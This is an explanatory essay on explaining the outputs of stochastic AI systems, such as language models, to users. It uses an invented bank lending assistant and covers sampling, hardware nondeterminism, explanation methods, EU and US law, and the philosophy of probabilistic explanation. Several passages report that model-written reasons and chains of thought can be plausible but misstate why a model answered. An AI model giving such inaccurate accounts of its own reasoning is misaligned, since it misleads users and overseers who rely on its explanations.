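# Explaining the behaviour of learned stochastic systems to the people who use them

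## What a learned stochastic system is and how its behaviour is explained

A learned stochastic system is a computer system that is trained on data and draws its output at random from a range of possible outputs. Training sets the probability of each possible answer to a question, and the system picks one according to those probabilities each time someone asks. The large language models behind chatbots work this way, and so do the diffusion models that turn written descriptions into pictures. Asking the same question twice can therefore produce two different answers, even if nothing has broken or changed.

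In the usual notation, Q(y | x) is the probability that the system gives output y when the input is x. The output distribution for x is the set of these probabilities, one for each possible y, and they add up to 1. A draw is one y that the system produces. A deterministic program is the special case in which, for each input, a single output has probability 1. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) treat Q as the complete description of what a stochastic AI does, so explaining the AI means explaining Q.

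In an invented example, a bank uses a lending assistant built on a language model. Staff paste in a loan application and the assistant answers "approve", "refer" (to a human underwriter) or "decline". For one application, it answers "approve" 60% of the time, "refer" 30% and "decline" 10%. If the same application states a lower income, the figures become 30%, 30% and 40%. Real models can also give different answers to the same prompt. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had the small open model Qwen3-8B decide whether a job candidate should get an interview, running each prompt 100 times. Across eight prompts chosen because the answers varied between yes and no, the model answered yes 46.3% of the time on average. Because the prompts were chosen this way, the figure doesn't estimate how often hiring models vary in their answers in general.

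### From scores to a draw

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is a setting called temperature. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a clarifying question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At T = 1, the exponentials of these scores are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. Dividing each by their sum, 19.125, gives the probabilities in the middle row below.

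| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask to clarify | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every row. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and raising it spreads probability more evenly. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software takes the highest-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. Many systems also limit the draw to the k most probable tokens (top-k), or to the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set total (top-p).

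The computer draws an answer by generating a number between 0 and 1 and looking up which answer's range contains it. For the lending assistant, approve covers 0 to 0.6, refer covers 0.6 to 0.9 and decline covers 0.9 to 1, so 0.72 gives "refer". The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is determined entirely by its starting value, the seed. The same seed, model, input, software and arithmetic produce the same draws in the same order. Hydari and Iqbal supply code that loads two separate copies of the small model GPT-2, gives both the same seed, and checks that they sample identical text. They compare this to a Monte Carlo simulation, which people describe in terms of probability even though anyone with the seed can replay a given run exactly.

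The system builds an answer by appending each drawn token to the text so far and computing new scores for the next one, so an early difference affects the scores for every later token. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of just 20 tokens. Nobody can write out an output distribution that large, so people run the system many times and sort the results into groups. If the lending assistant replies in sentences, its 60/30/10 split is already a grouping of this kind.

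### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

Real services often give different answers to the same question even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw and so should give the same answer every time. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

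The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server handles many people's requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. Scores therefore shift slightly with the traffic, and when two tokens are nearly tied, the highest-scoring one can change. When He and colleagues used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. These routines were slower. In a separate timing test, a job that took 26 seconds on the standard software took 42 on the best repeatable version.

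How much this matters depends on the task. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit one. Nine points is about three problems, a difference due only to hardware and batch size. At one point where two runs diverged, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

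Yuan and colleagues attribute the changed order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines quotes that account and rejects it, because the routines involved give identical results when the batch is the same. The 1,000 identical texts are good evidence for the batch explanation, at least on that model and server, while Yuan's own measurements fit either explanation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the same errors can also alter token probabilities, and so the text, during normal sampling above temperature zero. So logging the seed may not be enough for the bank to replay a disputed decision, particularly if an outside company runs the model.

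### Four places where chance enters

The random draw is the most visible source of chance. For an applicant, rounding effects can be grouped with it, since nobody without access to the system can tell the two apart. An engineer has to keep them separate because a seed controls only the draw.

The training run is another source of randomness. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, and some methods deliberately add more randomness. Dropout, for instance, randomly switches off some of the network's internal signals during training but leaves them all on in use. If the bank trained the lending assistant twice on the same records, one version might give 60/30/10 for our application and the other 45/40/15. The applicant never sees this variation because the bank has installed one version, with a fixed Q, by the time the application arrives.

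Chance also comes from the environment when the system is an agent, meaning one that takes actions and responds to their results. For example, an assistant that looks up a credit record on Monday may find it changed on Tuesday. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) sorts explanation methods by whether the environment is stochastic and, separately, by whether the agent's rule for choosing actions is. This distinction is useful because an agent whose rule involves no randomness can still get varying results, and an explanation of the rule alone would omit that variation.

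The last source of variation is the explanation method itself. Several popular methods test the system on randomly altered inputs, so running one twice on an unchanged system can produce two different explanations. A user who sees the explanation change may well conclude that the system changed.

### Chance in the system and uncertainty about the world

"Approve 60%" means that the assistant says "approve" in 60% of runs, not that the applicant has a 60% chance of repaying. That share depends partly on the temperature setting. If the answer depends on a single token, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. This turns 60/30/10 into roughly 78/20/2, with no new information about the applicant. At temperature zero the assistant would approve every time, however doubtful the loan.

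Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in what is being predicted, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, for which no extra data will improve on a forecast of 50% heads. A language model can produce that forecast even when there is no randomness in its output.

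A model can also describe a probability distribution correctly but fail to sample from it. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not predict the choice. If the choices were even, an attacker would succeed 75% of the time. Three Gemini models could describe this even policy correctly, but over 1,024 separate calls to each, their choices were so uneven that an attacker who had watched the pattern would succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time. In related tests on simple number-picking tasks, changing the temperature did not fix the mismatch between the requested and actual distributions. Explaining a system's stated probabilities therefore does not explain its output frequencies, or vice versa.

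Researchers dispute whether the aleatoric and epistemic labels fit language models. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) treats variation across repeated runs as a mixture of both, while *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division too crude because it lumps together different mechanisms inside the model. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, shows that even epistemic uncertainty has no settled meaning. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two candidate models that make contradictory predictions with complete certainty. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by disagreement between the candidates, but close to its minimum if measured by how many candidates remain. A bank that tells an applicant "the system was uncertain" therefore conveys little unless it also says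 what it measured.

### The kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many altered copies of the application (income changed, job title blanked out) and runs the system on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the coefficients as the scores. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players. It adds the features to the application one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the output.

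Suppose the assistant uses only two features, income and payment record. It approves 40% of the time when given neither, 50% with income alone, 45% with the record alone and 60% with both. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 12.5. The record adds 5 or 10 points, so its score is 7.5. The two scores add up to the full rise of 20 points. The number of possible orders grows rapidly with more features, so the software usually samples some of them.

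Both methods need a numerical output, which an answer like "approve" doesn't provide. For a stochastic system, the natural choice is the probability of approval. If the bank can see only the answers, it has to estimate this probability for every altered copy by running the system repeatedly. With 100 runs and a true approval rate of 60%, each estimate still has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

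A counterfactual explanation describes how the output would have differed if the input had been different. For a deterministic system, it might read "with a lower income you would have been declined". For the lending assistant, an accurate explanation gives probabilities instead. With the lower stated income, the chance of approval falls from 60% to 30% and the chance of a decline rises from 10% to 40%.

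Example-based explanations use other cases to explain a result. The bank might show the applicant how the assistant handled three earlier applications with similar income and debts, or show the training records that most affected the result. People find cases easy to grasp, but the applicant has to guess which similarity mattered.

A surrogate model is a simpler model trained to imitate a complicated one. The bank could fit a small decision tree to thousands of the assistant's answers and read off a rule such as "approve if income is above 2,500 a month and there are no missed payments". The tree shows the 30% and the 10% only if its tips store percentages rather than just the most common answer. Either way, the applicant sees how the imitation works rather than how the assistant does. LIME also imitates the complicated model, but with a formula that holds only near one application, and Suzuki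 and Wang list it among the surrogates.

In a model-written explanation, the language model supplies the reasons, either before answering, in reasoning text called a chain of thought, or afterwards when somebody asks. For example, a model might write, "I approved this application because the applicant has been in steady work for six years." Such explanations are easy to produce and read well. But Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, warn researchers who use these models that the reply may be a textbook list of what ought to matter, regardless of how the model reached its answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the same worry about chains of thought, citing experiments in which they often misstated why a model had given its answer.

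### Faithfulness, plausibility and what exactly is being explained

That worry rests on a distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the behaviour, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person, whether or not it is true. Suppose the assistant writes that steady work made the difference, but the bank then deletes the employment history and still gets 60/30/10. The explanation was plausible but, on that evidence, unfaithful. A printout of every weight in the model, along with the seed, would be faithful but useless to the applicant. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) therefore define explainability as requiring both accuracy, which they call completeness, and ease of understanding.

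Whether an explanation is accurate depends on what it is meant to explain. Surveys of the field commonly separate explanations of a single case from explanations of a model's general behaviour. The bank's auditor, for example, might ask what drives referrals across all applications, which is a question about general behaviour. With a stochastic system, a question about a single case can concern either the output distribution or one draw from it. Suppose the applicant got "refer". She might ask why her application had a 30% chance of referral, which is a question about the distribution. She might also ask why she got "refer" today when "approve" was twice as likely, which is a question about the draw.

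Attributions, counterfactuals, similar cases and surrogates, when they describe Q, are the same whether the draw was approve, refer or decline. A model-written explanation does change with the draw, because the system samples the reasons as well as the answer. But if the assistant draws its answer first and writes the reasons afterwards, those reasons played no part in the draw, even though they may seem to explain the individual result. Two applicants with identical files can get "refer" and "approve" because the random number generator produced 0.72 for one and 0.41 for the other, and these numbers don't depend on anything about the applicants.

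## What researchers, users and the law ask of an explanation

Psychologists and philosophers have long studied what people accept as an explanation, and Miller (2018) collected their findings for computer scientists in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. He surveyed more than 250 publications and drew four conclusions. People want to know why one thing happened rather than another. They pick out one or two causes from many. They fit an explanation to what the listener already believes, as in a conversation. They also find causes more satisfying than probabilities, so an applicant who asks why she got "refer" probably doesn't want to hear about a random number. This makes it hard to give a satisfying explanation of a system whose behaviour is a set of probabilities.

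### How people explain things to each other

Miller calls the alternative that didn't happen the foil. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" can mean "rather than leave it closed" or "rather than turn on the air conditioning". "Because she was hot" answers the first question but not the second, since being hot would explain turning on the air conditioning equally well. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller holds that a good answer cites a cause of the actual event that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. This makes explaining easier, because the explainer can leave out everything the two cases share.

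Our applicant could have several foils in mind. She might ask why she got "refer" rather than "approve", why her neighbour got "approve" when she didn't, or why the bank's answer today differs from last week's. If the neighbour earns more, income may explain the difference. If the neighbour's file is identical to hers, the only difference is the random number, and philosophers disagree about whether that counts as an answer.

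People also choose among causes in fairly regular ways. They explain the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger by its faulty seals rather than the oxygen in the air, because oxygen is present at every launch and faulty seals are unusual. They favour deliberate acts too. In an experiment that Miller describes, participants read about a road accident caused by ice. They rated the explanation highest when somebody had sprayed water on the road on purpose, lower when somebody had put it there by accident, and lowest when it came from a storm.

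Miller's slogan "Probabilities probably don't matter" covers two claims. The first is that a statistical regularity doesn't satisfy people as an explanation. Suppose someone takes a ball from a bag that holds only red balls and asks why it is red. "All the balls in the bag are red" is a poor answer, and "somebody painted it" is a better one. Miller also gives the example of a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam. Hearing that most of the class scored about 50% won't satisfy her. She would rather know why the class did badly, and better still why she did. These examples are persuasive, but they rely on the reader's intuition rather than on experiments.

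Experiments have tested the other claim, that people don't simply prefer the explanation most likely to be true. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who had gained weight and felt tired and sick. Participants preferred one cause, pregnancy, to a combination of three (she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had a stomach virus). The psychologist Tania Lombrozo objected that one cause may simply be more probable than three together. In her own study, she gave participants figures that made the combination of separate illnesses more likely than the single illness. Participants still preferred a single cause, but less strongly, and the preference weakened further when she stated the joint probability outright.

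So people seem able to use probabilities when they get them in a convenient form. The Cheryl experiments studied a preference for simplicity and didn't test whether "30% of runs" would leave a loan applicant dissatisfied. Miller's advice to keep probabilities but also give their causes is still sensible for the bank. "The assistant refers 30% of applications like yours" resembles the poor answer to the student. From "Your income and payment record raise the chance of approval from 40% to 60%", the applicant at least learns where a percentage comes from, though not why this particular run ended in "refer".

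### How researchers judge explanations

Miller describes what people like in an explanation, but researchers also need a way to test whether an explanation is good. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sets out three levels of test, which differ in cost and realism.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. The bank's underwriters would work through applications with and without explanations, and the researcher would count the mistakes they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim want explanations written by people as a baseline for this test. Human-grounded evaluation gives ordinary people a simpler task, such as reading an application and an explanation and predicting the assistant's answer. Functionally-grounded evaluation measures a stand-in for understanding, such as the number of branches in a decision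 tree, without involving people. It is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in is a good one.

Researchers need to adjust the prediction task for a stochastic system. Somebody who understood the lending assistant perfectly would predict "approve" for our application every time and be right in only 60% of runs. A researcher who scored each prediction against a single run would count the other 40% as errors, even though the participant had misunderstood nothing. Asking participants to predict the 60/30/10 split instead would avoid this.

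Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for explanation comes from incompleteness, meaning that nobody has written down everything the system should do. They separate this from uncertainty, which engineers can measure and reason about formally. For example, an estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain even when the problem is fully specified. By this standard, the 60/30/10 split doesn't by itself create a need for an explanation, because the bank can measure it. The need arises because nobody can list in advance every unfair ground for refusing a loan. That is reasonable from the bank's side, but the applicant can't reason about a split she hasn't seen.

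The longest list of criteria in common use is the Co-12, introduced in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022). Its twelve properties all have names beginning with "co". The right-hand column below applies each one to an invented letter from the bank.

| Property | What it asks for | How the bank's letter could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Truth about the system (faithfulness) | It cites employment history, which had no effect |
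| Completeness | The whole of the system's behaviour | It mentions income but not the payment record |
| Consistency | Identical explanations for identical inputs | Two runs of LIME on one file rank the factors differently |
| Continuity | Similar explanations for similar inputs | A tiny rise in income reorders the factors |
| Contrastivity | Answers to "why not?" and "what if?" | Its reasons for a referral would fit an approval equally well |
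| Covariate complexity | Concepts that people understand | It cites an internal variable with no everyday meaning |
| Compactness | Brevity | It lists sixty factors |
| Composition | Clear format and order | The main factor is in a footnote |
| Confidence | Information about probability | It omits that the same file usually gets "approve" |
| Context | Fit with the user's needs | Only an engineer could act on it |
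| Coherence | Agreement with what the user believes (plausibility) | It states that a higher income counted against her |
| Controllability | A way for the user to question or adjust it | She can't ask a follow-up question |

Researchers still use the list. For example, *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, takes several tests from it. But practice has often fallen short of such standards. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. Only 22% of the papers tested the method on people, and about 5% tested it on experts in the relevant field.

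The twelve properties assume that the system gives one prediction for each input. This holds if the prediction is the output distribution, but if it is a single draw from that distribution, two of the properties can conflict. If a bank's system returns "approve" for one applicant and "refer" for another with an identical file, consistency requires the same explanation for both, while contrastivity requires an explanation that distinguishes a referral from an approval. The bank can satisfy both properties only by explaining the distribution instead of the individual result, or by counting the random number used for the draw as part of the input.

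### Faithful, short and easy to understand

Even with chance set aside, a letter can do well on one property and badly on another. "The log-odds of referral against approval are −0.69" is exact and short, but few applicants could use it. "Your income was too low" is short and clear, but it omits that the assistant approves this application, at this income, in 60 runs out of 100. A table of approval rates for every combination of income, debt, job and payment record would be faithful, and each line would be easy to read, but the table would be too long for anyone to read in full.

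*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes a three-way trade-off in simplified models of complicated systems. Making such a model simpler, more accurate or valid for a wider range of cases usually makes it worse in the other respects. The SHAP score of 12.5 for income in the earlier example illustrates this, because it is an average that matches neither of the two cases behind it. An engineer who knows how the method works can allow for this, but Mittelstadt and colleagues worry that lay users may take the approximation for a description of how the system works. They compare the approximation to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. People can rely on such a model safely only if they know where it fails.

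Explanations are harder to keep short when a system's behaviour involves chance. A short letter about a deterministic system needs room for a cause or two, but one about the lending assistant also needs percentages, and probably a sentence on what they mean, since readers could easily mistake "60%" for their chance of repaying the loan.

### What users say they want

People ask these systems more than "why?". Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, searched eight databases and reviewed 100 articles reporting user studies. They draw on earlier work that sorts users' questions into "how", "why", "why not", "what if", "how to" and "what else". Miller cites user studies by Lim and Dey, on software that adapts to its surroundings, in which "why not?" was a common question. This fits his view that people have a foil in mind. Someone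 refused a loan will probably also care about "how to", because she wants to know what to change before she applies again.

Different groups also want different explanations. An engineer looking for faults can use a list of feature scores, and researchers built many of the standard methods for users like this. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) argue that such methods help experts debug and improve a model but often fail everyday users. They tried starting from the user's mental model, the picture of the task that a person already has.

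Naveed and colleagues studied software that detects fake product reviews. They interviewed ten people about how they judge whether a review is genuine. The interviewees mentioned signs of real experience with the product, whether the story was coherent, whether the emotion was believable and what motives the reviewer might have. The researchers wrote these cues into prompts for a language model, which then explained the detector's verdicts in ordinary sentences. They recruited 166 people online to compare these explanations with a standard method that highlights the words that most influenced the detector. Participants rated the written explanations as easier to understand, more satisfying, more persuasive and more helpful for making a decision, and reported more trust.

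The result is useful to anyone who writes for the public, but it is weaker evidence of a better explanation than it appears. The two versions differed in format as well as content, so some of the preference may be for sentences over highlighted words. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that the highlighting was not a like-for-like competitor. A more serious problem is that they told the language model to mention cues that people find meaningful, and the detector may have relied on quite different ones. The ratings therefore measure how plausible the explanations seemed, but don't test whether they were faithful to the detector.

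What people say they want from an explanation can be a poor guide to what is accurate or useful. Nauta and colleagues report that several researchers argue user studies favour simple explanations close to what people already expect over ones that reflect the system more accurately. People may also want something that doesn't help them, which only an experiment on their decisions could reveal. Miller notes that if the explainer's aim is to win trust, a less likely explanation that convinces people might serve better than the true one. A bank that designs its letters by asking applicants which version they like best could end up favouring convincing explanations over true ones without intending to.

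The fake-review study also can't show what people want to know when a system might give a different answer next time. An applicant who doesn't know that the assistant samples its answers has no reason to ask about sampling. If a survey found little demand for information about randomness, the reason could be that respondents didn't know the system involved any.

### What European law requires

A legal duty to explain doesn't depend on what the applicant thinks to ask. In the European Union, the main such duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what it requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The firm told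 her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

An Austrian court appointed an expert to advise on what the firm had to tell her. The expert thought she should get the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert thought the firm should also give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

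The CJEU held instead that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, because an ordinary person couldn't follow them. The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court might accept telling her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The firm can't refuse outright by claiming a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on each side.

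The right exists so that people can contest a decision, and to do that they must first understand the reasons for it. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. Under that ruling, even a credit score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The lending assistant's "decline" could well qualify if staff usually follow it.

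The judgment does not address systems that might have answered differently on the same data. But if the bank's procedure includes a random draw, a description that omits the draw may not describe the procedure "actually applied". In the Austrian case, the woman received one result while the operator acted on another, and the CJEU held that the firm must explain the result behind the refusal. A bank could unintentionally make the same mistake. If it reruns a declined application to write its letter, it has a 60% chance of getting "approve" and explaining a result that the applicant never had.

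Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, people can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The article covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, but only decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, points out that the article matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. For the bank, those are probably cases in which an underwriter reads the assistant's answer and then makes a real decision of her own.

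It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. A week before that date, an amending regulation came into force. The National Law Review reports that it postponed the date for listed high-risk systems, including credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's law firm note *Digital Omnibus AI* places the delayed requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, so read literally, the delay doesn't affect it and people can already use it. But the rule for deciding which systems are high-risk is itself in Chapter III. If that rule doesn't apply until December 2027, a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system in the legal sense before then. Until a court decides, it seems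 safer for a bank to plan around the literal reading.

### What American law requires

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down a consumer's application must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. "You did not reach the qualifying score" isn't specific enough. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help. If the lender uses a scoring system, it can name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of those who only just passed.

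That method supplies the kind of foil Miller describes, since it explains why the applicant was refused when others narrowly passed. The duty comes from the statute, so it applies regardless of what guidance on algorithms the regulator issues or withdraws. Lenders can't avoid it by using a model they find hard to explain.

### A reason for one draw among several

Suppose our applicant's run ends in "decline", which happens 10% of the time. The bank must write down a reason, and "low income" is the obvious candidate, since a lower income would have raised the chance of a decline to 40%. But the runs that end in "approve" use the same income. If the bank identifies her weakest factors by comparing her file with other people's, it will get the same list whether the run ends in "approve" or "decline".

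Under the CJEU's suggestion, the bank would tell her how far different data would have changed the result. But nine runs in ten on the same data would have given her something other than a decline. If she wants to contest the decision, that is probably the most useful fact the bank has. If the letter mentioned only income, she would believe she must earn more before applying again, when resubmitting the same form would probably be enough.

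An accurate statement such as "The generator produced 0.93" wouldn't help her much either, because she can't act on it. A faithful letter would have to say which features of her file set the chance of a decline at 10%, and that a random draw decided the outcome. Neither legal system specifies whether the draw counts as a reason. American law requires the lender to give the factors it considered, and it would be hard to argue that the bank considered a random number.

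Miller's evidence about deliberate acts suggests also looking at the human choices behind the decision. Somebody at the bank, or at the company that supplies the model, chose to run the assistant with sampling switched on, although nobody chose the value 0.93. At temperature zero, the assistant would have approved this application, barring rounding effects. The applicant can reasonably ask why the bank lets chance into lending decisions at all, and the bank should be able to answer because the question is about a human choice.

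## Whether the outcome of a chance process can be explained

It is easier to explain why the bank uses random draws than to explain why one draw produced a "decline", which may be impossible. Philosophers of science have argued about such cases since the early 1960s, usually using the examples of radioactive atoms and biased coins. A uranium atom may decay in the next minute or last for billions of years, and on the standard reading of quantum physics, nothing about the atom determines which will happen. Philosophers disagree about whether a physicist who knows the exact probability of decay can explain why the atom decayed.

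### Showing that the event was likely

Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, distinguished two ways of explaining an event. In a deductive explanation, the event follows from a strict law. For example, the flame turned yellow because this crystal is a sodium salt and all sodium salts turn a flame yellow. In an inductive explanation, a statistical law makes the event probable but does not guarantee it. For example, John Jones recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin. Almost everyone who takes penicillin for this infection recovers quickly, so there was good reason to expect that Jones would too.

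Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, put the pattern in symbols. The law p(G, F) = r means that a thing of kind F has probability r of being G. Together with the premise that Jones is F (he took penicillin), the law supports with strength r the conclusion that he is G (he recovered quickly). Hempel wanted r to be high because he thought an acceptable answer to "why did it happen?" must show that people could reasonably have expected the event.

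A "decline" with a probability of 10% fails this test, so on Hempel's account nobody can explain it. Even "approve", at 60%, probably falls short of what he called practical certainty.

What counts as an explanation also depends on what people know. Papineau (1985) imagines an old patient who recovers after taking penicillin, although only 10% of old patients do, compared with 90% of patients in general. The general figure seems to explain the recovery, but if the patient had stayed ill, the figure for old patients would have explained that equally well. Hempel's rule for such conflicts was to use the narrowest relevant class that current knowledge supports, which leaves the old patient's recovery unexplained. Suppose the bank knows only that the assistant declines nearly everyone with debts. It could then explain our applicant's "decline" by her debts, but it would lose this explanation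 if it ran her file a hundred times and found that the assistant declines it only 10% of the time. It seems wrong that learning more about the assistant should make its answer inexplicable, unless the first explanation was never any good.

Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, adds the case of a wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black. Hempel's account can explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black. It also can't explain why the wheel stopped at any particular place, since each has a probability of 1%, even though the wheel must stop somewhere. Long replies from a language model raise the same problem, because almost any exact wording is extremely improbable. At best, Hempel's account could explain why the reply belonged to some broad group, such as approvals.

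### Listing what was relevant

In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon argues that high probability is neither sufficient nor necessary for an explanation. To show that it isn't sufficient, he describes a man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. Every man who takes the pills avoids pregnancy, so the outcome follows from a true law, but the pills are irrelevant to it.

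Salmon proposed statistical relevance instead, where a factor is relevant if it changes the probability of the outcome. To explain an event, one sorts cases into classes by the relevant factors until no further factor would change the probability within a class. One then states which class the event belongs to and how probable the outcome is in that class.

Salmon's example uses two crooked pennies. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and players toss them equally often, so half of all tosses come up heads. When a toss lands heads, naming the first penny as the one tossed raises the probability of that result from 0.5 to 0.9, while naming the second lowers it to 0.1. Salmon counts the result as explained in both cases. He then adds a fair third penny. Naming it leaves the probability at 0.5, but he still counts a head from it as explained, because the listener now knows which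 of the three processes produced it. For Salmon, an explanation consists of the relevant factors and doesn't have to give anyone a reason to expect the event.

On this account, the bank can explain a "decline". It would find everything in the application that changes the assistant's probabilities, then tell the applicant that applications like hers have a 10% chance of a decline. The method usefully leaves out factors that made no difference, such as the employment history in the earlier example. But the letter would be the same after an "approve", so an applicant who wanted to know what went wrong in her case might reasonably feel that the bank hadn't told her.

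### Describing the mechanism

Railton thinks an explanation should also describe how the outcome came about. A falling barometer predicts bad weather well but doesn't explain it. Even the fall in air pressure explains it poorly without a description of how low pressure produces rain.

His main example is alpha decay, in which an atomic nucleus emits a small cluster of particles. In uranium-238, the escaping cluster has an energy of about 4.2 units, while the barrier around the nucleus is 24.2 units high. The cluster could never escape under classical physics, but under quantum theory it has a tiny probability of getting through the barrier.

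Railton's explanation of one decay has three parts. First, physicists derive from quantum theory that every undisturbed uranium-238 nucleus has the same probability of decaying in a period of length t:

P(decay within t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

Here λ is the decay constant of uranium-238. Second, they note that this nucleus is uranium-238 and that no outside radiation disturbed it, and they deduce its probability of decaying. The mean life of such a nucleus is 6.5 billion years, so its chance of decaying in any one year is about 1 in 6.5 billion. Third, they add that the nucleus did decay.

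Such an account doesn't show that the decay had to happen or that anyone should have expected it. Railton doesn't see this as a flaw, because neither was true, and he writes that asking for more is asking for "chances without chance".

The third part seems to explain nothing, since it only repeats what the questioner already knew. Richard Jeffrey, whom Railton quotes, preferred to speak of understanding the process, because the explanation is the same whatever the outcome. Railton answers that stating the outcome lets us go on to explain its effects. A nearby photographic plate has a mark because the nucleus decayed, not because it had a tiny chance of decaying. Similarly, the actual "decline" explains why the applicant didn't get the money. That is a good reason to report the outcome, but it concerns the effects of the decline rather than its causes.

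The bank can meet only part of Railton's standard. It can describe the draw exactly, from the scores through the softmax formula to the random number. But physicists derive λ from a theory of the nucleus, whereas the bank gets its 10% by running the model and has no comparable theory of why these weights give this application that figure. That missing explanation is most of what the applicant would want from a mechanism.

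### Why this, and why this rather than that

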